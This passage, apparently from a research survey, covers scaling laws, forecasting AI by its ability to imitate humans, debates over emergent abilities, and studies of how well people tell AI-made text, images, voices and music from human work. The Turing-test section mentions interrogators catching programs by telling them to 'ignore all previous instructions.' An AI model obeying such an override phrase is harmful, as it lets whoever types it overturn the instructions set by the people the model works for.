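The calculation depends on subtracting the right floor. For Chinchilla, the original formula implies that an ideal judge needs 13 tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies 19. Further refits may change the figure again. Mlodozeniec and Frei calculated the best mathematically possible fit for each of four published sets of training runs, and found that the standard fitting procedure left an error between 2% and 180% larger than the best fit did.

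Estimates of the entropy of English disagree. Liu converts the original Chinchilla floor to about 0.54 bits per character. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and got a range of 0.6 to 1.3. The best compression programs for Wikipedia suggest about 0.8, and most estimates are close to that. But at Liu's conversion rate, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.63 bits per character. No predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy, so 0.8 must be too high for the text that DeepMind used. Part of the disagreement presumably comes from differences in the texts and in how programs divide them into tokens.

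Almost all of these estimates are upper limits, because a better predictor could still find a pattern that earlier ones missed. Liu gives the example of a string of digits from the middle of π, which looks random even though a short program can generate it exactly.

The floor may also depend on how much of a text the model can read. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four open models predict the next character as the preceding text grows longer. On web pages, the uncertainty was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. It also kept falling on Wikipedia, but seemed to level off on poetry. These results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, though the decline is very slow. If a floor fitted to models with a limited context is too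 high for long documents, the models are further from human text than their reducible loss suggests. An ideal judge of a whole book would then need less text than the formula implies, because it could notice contradictions between chapters.

### How much weaker human judges are

Nobody has measured the human handicap well. When Barnett and Besiroglu polled their colleagues, the median guess was that a person needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, with a middle range of roughly 10 to 290. Liu made a rough estimate from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a machine. The players' accuracy, combined with a guess at GPT-4's reducible loss, implies a handicap of only 5 to 14. This estimate is shaky because the game used several models and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute.

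Uncertainty about the handicap translates into much larger uncertainty about compute. A handicap of 53 instead of 10 lets a model produce 5.3 times as much text before a person catches it. Achieving the same gain by lowering the loss would take about 50,000 times the compute at the original exponents. The colleagues' whole middle range, from 10 to 290, corresponds to a factor of about three billion in compute.

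An experiment could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to stop as soon as they are 90% sure whether a person or a language model wrote it. Researchers would then compare the volunteers' speed with that of an ideal judge. Liu objects that nobody can calculate the ideal judge's speed, because nobody knows how likely a person was to write a phrase that has never appeared before. Liu suggests asking volunteers to tell apart two language models instead, because their probabilities are known exactly.

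Even a good measurement might not carry over to later models, because the formula treats every nat of evidence alike, while readers notice some errors much more easily than others. They would instantly notice a dead character who starts talking, though the mistake barely affects the loss. Using "however" 10% too often in a long text gives an ideal judge good evidence, but readers would probably never notice it. If developers remove the conspicuous errors first, people's handicap grows, and models pass sooner than a constant factor would predict.

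### What passing as human proves

Barnett and Besiroglu use imitation to estimate how much compute a model needs to match an expert's competence. They assume that a model whose work nobody can tell from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify. Since most games are shorter, the program must play at about grandmaster level. The reverse does not hold, because a program that plays far better than any person may be easy to recognise for that reason. The compute needed for imitation is therefore an upper limit on the compute needed for competence.

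A weak judge undermines the assumption, because a model passes sooner and its passing proves less. For example, a reader may be unable to tell a real scientific paper from one that reports an experiment nobody performed. Software is a fairer test because the judge can run it. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) therefore states the assumption in terms of a whole code repository that either an expert programmer or an AI might have written.

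The length of text that a model must sustain is another guess. Barnett and Besiroglu's colleagues put it mostly between 3,000 and 140,000 tokens for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis' explainer *Now THIS is forecasting* reports that the method, combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Epoch AI warns users of its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* not to take the results as the authors' overall view.

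Liu used the same scaling law without any of those projections and reached a very different conclusion, that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT. With a handicap of 10 and odds of 10 to 1, GPT-4 should pass as human for about 150 words. A typical scientific paper has 4,000, and a model that could pass for that long would need two billion times GPT-4's compute, which would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Under the Direct Approach, short imitations take little compute and long ones take an absurd amount, which fits a period in which machines wrote convincing paragraphs well before they could do research. But it also suggests that developers would look for a route to research that needs less compute than imitation.

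### Imitation and prediction

In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that language models improve rapidly up to the human level because people wrote all the text they learn from, but that they may stall there. Some writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, had instead expected machines to pass quickly through the human range of ability because they saw nothing special about it. Ord thinks new kinds of training might carry the models further, but perhaps at the slower pace of earlier AI research. He grants that a model that stalled at the human level could still know more subjects than any one person and write faster.

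Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that these models learn to predict human text, which can be much harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A person can produce such a list by multiplying primes, but a model would have to factor each number to predict what follows it, which is vastly harder. Similarly, a model has to anticipate a scientific result that the scientist writing it up only has to report. An actress who can predict and perform another person's exact errors need not be as error-prone as that person, and the same is true of a model. The training task therefore continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human level.

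Some commenters on the post accepted this conclusion but not all of the reasoning. A model can train on an arbitrarily hard task without becoming good at it, just as a calculator can compute ever more digits of π without becoming intelligent. The reward for superhuman prediction may also be tiny, since a skill needed for only a few rare tokens barely changes the average loss.

There is some evidence that models predict better than people. Liu mentions a 2022 comparison in which GPT-3 and similar models seemed to be better than humans at guessing what comes next, and Chinchilla's 0.63 bits is below the 0.7 that Branwen took as the human level, though on different text. Yet GPT-3 did not write as well as a good author. Ord may therefore be describing the quality of a model's output, and Yudkowsky the skill that prediction demands. A model that has learned to anticipate a mediocre essayist's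 clichés will supply them when it continues the essay. As long as training rewards only prediction, the model's writing could stay near the human level however good its predictions become.

### Training on correct answers

Developers no longer train models only to predict text. Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI scaled up next-token training a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, between 2018 and 2023. OpenAI scaled it up another tenfold for GPT-4.5 and soon retired that model. Developers turned to reinforcement learning instead. They take a model that has already learned from human text, have it attempt a problem many times, check the answers, and make the successful attempts more likely.

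Reinforcement learning does not require a model's solution to be one a person would have written. It can move the model away from the distribution of human text, so the model's loss on that text may rise while its ability improves. The Direct Approach then has nothing to measure. Reinforcement learning is also closer to what Sutton wanted. *The Bitter Lesson* ends by calling for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have already discovered.

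Ord expects this kind of training to run into its own limits. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from OpenAI's results that developers must increase reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute on its answers. Developers could make such increases only because they started from a very low base. So far, though, the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen more than twice as fast since the first reasoning models as before.

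In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord attributes the recent leaps to training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. An AI learning to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

An OpenAI model clearly went beyond its examples in May 2026, when it disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős proposed in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Disproving this requires showing that some arrangements have markedly more such pairs. Ord finds the disproof impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

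Nobody had found a disproof before, so the model was not repeating something people had written. Imitation could still explain the result in principle, because mathematicians prove new theorems and a good enough copy of one would too. But by Liu's arithmetic, training a copy that could sustain a whole research paper would take far more compute than any training run to date. The OpenAI model evidently found the disproof in a way that takes less compute.

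Ord points out that people still chose the questions, and that AI systems have yet to invent a new branch of mathematics as Shannon did with information theory. The disproof also comes from a field where answers are unusually easy to check. No program can reliably check whether an essay is wise or a song is moving. For such work, developers still depend on human examples and ratings, and Ord's plateau remains a real possibility.

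## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

Branwen claims that a large enough model will switch from memorising sums to doing them, and Yudkowsky remarked that many abilities seemed to arrive at once with GPT-3. Both assume that a skill can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected the evidence for this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of score against training compute, the points stay close to random guessing and then rise well above it.

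One example is arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, scored far higher. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, which took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in its design or training. But Google's PaLM, which had no major change of design, beat chance once its training compute reached 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

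"Sudden" is a loose term here because there are few models of these sizes. The next smaller PaLM used about a tenth of the compute, so the ability could have developed gradually between the two. At recent growth rates, developers take about a year and a half to increase compute tenfold. The threshold also differs between models. LaMDA, another Google model, needed about 10^23 FLOP for the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds.

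### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

chance of a correct answer ≈ p^L

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

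| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A model's score can barely move while its accuracy on individual tokens improves from very poor to mediocre, then rise 46 points as that accuracy goes from 95% to 99%. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 50 questions, the model in the first row would more likely than not get none right, so it would seem to lack the ability entirely. Token errors are not really independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that treating them as independent was accurate enough to reproduce the shape of the published jumps.

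"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method explains the sudden jumps, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers showed steady improvement with model size in the same outputs. Under the strict scoring, a larger set of questions showed that even the small models performed above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as expected when every digit must be correct. This is consistent with the original evidence, in which GPT-3 managed four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion parameters, while much smaller versions managed three-digit sums.

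The team then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives full credit if the correct option in a multiple-choice question gets the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. The team also deliberately created jumps in small image networks, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities, by applying harsh scoring rules.

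Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that even among small models whose scores stayed near chance, larger ones assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because many jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. They also pointed out that one could not tell from the smooth curves at what scale the scores would start to rise.

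### Thresholds in loss

Plotting ability against loss instead of model size gave a stronger answer to the scoring argument. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on 12 tasks at regular intervals during training. A small model did about as well as a large one once it had reached the same loss.

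On eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of math word problems, all three models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

On the exam questions, the threshold remained under continuous scoring. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score (lower is better) improved earlier, but this was misleading, because a model can halve its score by spreading its probability across the options, without getting better at identifying the correct one. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The models did not beat 0.75 until loss passed the threshold. LaMDA's smooth Brier curves do not necessarily show that it was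 gradually learning the answers, either.

Exam scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the graph shows a bend rather than a step. The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Still, a forecaster who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no basis for predicting when the scores would start to rise.

### Same model, different seeds

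Researchers usually train only one model at each size because training is expensive. But the result depends partly on the random seed, a number the computer uses to generate the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 200 small models at each of several sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

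At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The likelihood of success rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Anyone who trained a single model at each size could therefore have seen a sharp jump or a nearly straight line, depending on luck.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each model on a continuous measure, its highest loss on any token of the answer, so strict scoring did not create them. The one abrupt change with size came at three layers, where highly successful runs first appeared, though most runs at that depth still failed. A model may therefore need to be much larger to be likely to learn an ability than to be able to learn it at all.

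The researchers could not afford to train full language models 80 times, so they took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset their final layers to random values, and continued training on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or more. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. Since guessing gives 25%, the difference was mainly whether a model had learned to reply with one of the offered letters, which is a much simpler skill than knowing law or history. Resetting a few layers is also only a rough substitute for training from scratch.

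Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when a skill appears. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, and compared ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the text. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, while some smaller ones never did. The point in training at which models learned it varied by seed, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

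In the run they examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model, less than 1% of training apart. At the same point, several attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that set how much weight each earlier token receives, changed. They had been spreading the weight almost evenly, and now concentrated it on the tokens needed for the task. The researchers inserted the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the copy saved just before the jump, and this alone gave it most of the missing ability.

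This is good evidence that some jumps are real changes in a model. But Baherwani and colleagues measured each jump on a single question, in small models and during training, so the result is weak evidence about how broad skills develop in commercial systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and leaves open which ones reflect a change in the underlying mechanism.

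### Smooth loss from many small jumps

If models acquire skills abruptly, it may seem odd that their loss falls so smoothly. The theory that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, makes the two compatible. If we rank these pieces, or skills, from most to least used, the theory assumes that the share of predictions that need the k-th skill is

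p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss on the predictions that need it from b to a, and that models learn the most useful skills first. A model with the first n skills still has the higher loss b on every prediction that needs a rarer one. Adding up those remaining losses gives

L_n ≈ a + constant × n^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to model size, and the reducible loss falls as a power law of size with exponent α. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills require larger datasets, and the loss falls as a power law of dataset size with exponent α/(α + 1).

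Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with this structure. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. With the frequencies they chose, the most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth most common about 0.05%. Loss on a single subtask typically stayed flat and then dropped sharply, but the average loss over all subtasks followed a power law.

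The pattern is less clear in real language. In the Pythia models, loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The theory can account for this if most tokens depend on many skills at once. The researchers acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

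They also sorted 10,000 predictions of a very small Pythia model into clusters that seemed to draw on the same skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The cluster sizes declined with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of 1.08. The method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, which is too large for this result to confirm or refute the prediction.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory, but in its version networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, which also produces a power law. We therefore cannot infer from the shape of the loss curve whether individual skills arrive suddenly. If the original theory is right, though, we might be able to forecast a skill by estimating how often the training text requires it.

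### How predictable task scores are

Forecasts of task scores have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could change the trend. Scores on a test of common sense moved up and down in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which trained models on some of the same text but offered more answer choices.

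Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). If a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4% but raises that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%, it now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the correct answer. On one science test, the log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute for about 90% of questions, but for only 40% when it was measured relative to the other options. Switching to the Brier score did not help, which weakens the hope in the "mirage" paper, by the same lead author, that continuous scoring would make abilities predictable.

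Holding the training data fixed does help. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a result that loss then tracks ability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokens. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had some success under such conditions. The team, mostly at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted each of 12 tests with the formula

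−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. The curve is S-shaped on the usual graph. If ten times the compute halves −ln Q, accuracy goes from 5% to 22%, 47%, 69% and 83% with successive tenfold increases. The all-or-nothing argument leads to the same formula when loss per token follows a power law with no floor, though the Apple team chose it because it fitted the data.

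Krajewski and colleagues predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems. Predicting loss first and then converting it into accuracy gave errors about three times as large. But a factor of 6.7 is only about 15 months of growth in the largest training runs, and they fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points above chance. Their method can therefore predict how an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. In 2023, OpenAI had reported a longer extrapolation, forecasting GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, but results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

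Commercial developers also change their data and methods, and train models further after the initial stage of predicting text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the best accuracy attainable with a given amount of initial training compute. It uses results from several thousand publicly downloadable models on six tests, and fits an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve reaches 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

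They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models held for the next period's. It held on four of the six tests, where the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The result is encouraging, but the check was not very demanding, because most of the periods lasted three months and it covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used.

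The best attainable score on hard mathematics kept rising. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers may have trained the later models on more text, but much of the gain in mathematics presumably came from better data and methods. A forecaster who extended the early relationship between size and score would have missed nearly all of that gain.

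*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also produces S-shaped curves, in which the share of problems a model solves rises slowly with the logarithm of compute, then quickly, and then levels off. Most of the paper's fits leave out about the first 1,500 hours of processor time, so they also provide little evidence about how an ability begins.

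### Whether the scoring rule fits the use

Loss can fall smoothly whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the scoring rule matches what people need. Someone adding up invoices needs every digit to be right, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for these uses, and the rise from 36% to 82% in the table is a large change in what the model is good for. Someone editing a machine-written letter cares more about the number of mistakes to correct, and would see gradual progress in the same model.

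Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. The sudden gain is real for the first user, even if the model has changed only slightly. But anyone who knew the trend in token accuracy and the length of the answer could have predicted it, at least in principle.

If a program can check each answer, a user can let the model try 100 times and keep any answer that works. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would then succeed at least once in about two-thirds of cases, provided the attempts were independent. The model could therefore become useful long before it scored well on single attempts.

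Passing for human work may also be close to an all-or-nothing test, because a viewer who notices one malformed hand will reject the whole photograph. If a picture has 20 details that could give it away, and a generator gets each of them right 90% of the time, only 12% of its pictures would have no visible fault. At 99% accuracy the figure would be 82%, and the public might well conclude that image generation had suddenly started to work.

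## Whether people can tell machine output from human output, and how use grew

Researchers test whether generated work passes for human by giving people a mixture of human and machine-made items and asking which is which. Guessing gives 50% if the two kinds are equally common. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, in which ordinary people were right 55.5% of the time on average. Results vary widely between tests, from no better than guessing in some to an average of 85% in one recent test of portraits. Much of the variation comes from who the judges were and what they had to judge, so the date of a test is a poor guide to its result.

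### Text

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to pick the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a five-minute version with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. The interrogator chatted with both at once on a split screen. A program wins a game if the interrogator picks it as the human, so a perfect imitation would win half the time. Over 1,023 games, the results were:

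| Program | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen picked it after trying five prompts on seven models. Without it, the models received only the goal of seeming human, recent news, and details of the experiment. GPT-4.5 lost to real people without the persona and beat them with it, with no further training.

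GPT-4.5's messages were still distinguishable from people's at a win rate of 73%, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The messages differed in ways that interrogators misread. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model fitted people's expectations of a human better than many humans did. They add that the human players might have done as well if told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

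The researchers then repeated the test with 15-minute games. Llama 3.1 won 56% of its games, ELIZA 17% and the newer GPT-5 59%. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but this doesn't mean it was a worse model, because once a program wins half its games, a higher score no longer shows a closer imitation.

Even so, the test was undemanding. In a typical five-minute game, each conversation had eight messages of at most 300 characters, so the interrogator judged the program on about four short texts. Texts this short are the easiest to imitate, according to the ideal-judge calculation. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either tactic. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts or pay for correct answers.

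In a simpler design, the player talks to only one partner and has to decide whether it is a human or a machine. *Who are you?* (2026) cites the two-minute chat game that Liu used to estimate the human handicap. The game's 1.5 million players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a bot.

### Images

The largest controlled comparisons use images, and their results disagree. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Microsoft online quiz that 12,500 people played in one week of August 2024. Each game showed 15 pictures drawn at random from about 350 real ones and 700 from generators such as DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. Players judged 62% of the pictures correctly. About two-thirds of the pictures were AI-made, so a player who labelled every picture as AI-made would have scored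 higher.

The Microsoft team had not picked pictures to fool people. Players did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes and city scenes. The three pictures they misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% correctly judged a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan to be real. A fast shutter had frozen the rotor blades of a helicopter in the picture.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports better performance, with participants correctly judging 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, more than 50,000 participants made nearly 750,000 judgements. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%.

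Two tests published within a few months of each other produced average scores 31 points apart, probably mainly because of how the pictures were selected. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used 120 deliberately difficult pictures, with the AI-made ones carefully selected from Midjourney's output. The 165 participants averaged 54%, and practice helped little. They took about seven seconds per picture, so haste may also have lowered their scores. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a test of 1,664 adults on portraits from generators available in July 2025. They averaged 85.2%, and half of them scored 90% or more.

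Accuracy also did not fall between 2023 and 2025, even though developers improved their generators. Participants in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) scored 61.3%, almost the same as Microsoft's players a year later and far below the portrait judges of 2025. People may have got used to the look of AI pictures, and portraits are the kind they judge best.

Microsoft's quiz also included faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a technique from 2014 that developers have largely replaced with diffusion. Players recognised fewer than half of these faces as fake, a lower rate than for faces from current diffusion generators. Roca and colleagues say this is because the GANs learned from photographs that look like amateur snapshots, while developers tuned the newer generators towards a polished studio look that people rate highly. Machines could therefore make faces that usually passed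 as real well before the boom in image generation. The newer systems can draw almost anything on request, an advance that a test of faces does not measure.

### Speech

Services such as ElevenLabs can clone a voice from a few minutes of recordings. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 40 speakers and to create 40 generic voices with matching accents. Fifty listeners heard a sentence from each generic voice and each real speaker, and judged 41% of the generic voices and 81% of the real ones to be human. Another fifty heard the clones and the same real recordings, and judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. The second group's overall accuracy was about 52%, not significantly better than guessing.

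Both groups heard the same real recordings, but listeners accepted far fewer of them as real when the fakes were good. Accuracy therefore moved closer to chance partly because people lost confidence in genuine speech. A third group, which heard all three kinds mixed together, accepted 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones as real.

Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, real or generated, and regenerated clips with obvious faults. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, left more of these clues in. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers with the same service and played real and cloned clips, about five seconds long on average, to 300 listeners. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices as such. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy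 was 57% on sentences read aloud, 77% on spontaneous speech and 83% on clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the follow-up was too small to separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

Ordinary conversation seems to remain difficult for machines. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played three listeners a clip from a real meeting and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. The best system, Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, fooled them in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on how it received the sample of the speaker's voice. A perfect clone would have fooled them in 50%. With so few listeners, these percentages are rough. The listeners noticed that the clones kept a steady pace and lacked the sounds of a room with other people in it. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested whole spoken dialogues, and its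 judges correctly identified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine. These results are consistent with the Apple experiments, in which sounding like a recording took much less compute than staying coherent.

### Music

The best-known figure for music comes from a November 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, whose headline was that AI fools 97% of listeners. Respondents heard three tracks, two of them AI-made. If success meant labelling all three correctly, someone guessing at random would have failed 87.5% of the time, and a listener who could correctly label 60% of individual tracks would have failed 78% of the time. The 97% figure therefore cannot be compared with the roughly 50% that guessing gives in other tests.

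Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more informative experiment. They collected songs that users of the music generator Suno had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, and paired them with songs that independent musicians had released by 2019, before such services existed. Each pair had one song of each kind, but participants could also answer that both or neither were AI-made, or that they could not tell. The team had 308 listeners after excluding people who failed an attention check or already knew any of the songs.

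Participants picked one song in a pair as AI-made in 57% of their answers. For random pairs, those picks were right 53% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. For pairs of closely similar songs, they were right 66% of the time, and for similar pairs with lyrics, 75%. Perhaps similar songs are easier because differences in genre and arrangement no longer distract from the voice and the sound quality. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music. The experiment used only five Suno songs for the random pairs and ten for the similar ones, so a different selection might have given different figures.

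Detection also depends on the generator. In *SONICS* (2024), listeners heard 25-second clips and recognised 82% of songs from Suno v3.5 as fake, but only 23% of those from one version of its competitor Udio. Suno's voices often sounded mechanical. Both companies released these systems in spring 2024, so the choice of product may have mattered more than a year or two of progress would have.

### Older and newer systems in the same test

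The clearest evidence on how quickly machines approached human output comes from tests that applied the same design to several systems. For text, Jones and Bergen had already used the one-partner format in two papers. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) repeated the comparison under more controlled conditions. For images, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) breaks the portrait results down by generator. For speech, Malinka and colleagues played sentences from an open-source system of 2022 and a commercial one of 2024 to forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for the police and courts.

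| Test | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Chats in which players judged the program human | GPT-3.5: 20% | GPT-4, best prompt: 50% |
| Synthetic English sentences that voice examiners caught | YourTTS: 94% | ElevenLabs: 65% |
| Meeting clips in which listeners chose the clone as real | XTTS-v2: 6% | Qwen3-TTS: 27% or 36% |
| AI portraits that viewers recognised | Imagen 3: 89% | GPT-4o: 80% |

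In the chat test, players judged real people to be human in 66% of games, so a perfect imitation would reach the same rate. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than ELIZA, a 1960s program that reached 22%. GPT-4 reached 54% in the 2024 test, and GPT-4o, with a persona, later reached 77%, which is higher than the 66% for real people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were released about a year and a half apart.

Every row moves in the direction expected from better generators, but at different rates, with only nine points between the two image generators. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an experiment with landscapes, buildings and interiors in which detection also fell substantially for more advanced models. Each series includes only two or three systems, too few to distinguish a sudden jump from rapid but continuous change. The text results are also harder to interpret because the researchers changed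 the prompt along with the model.

### How steady improvement produces a sudden fall

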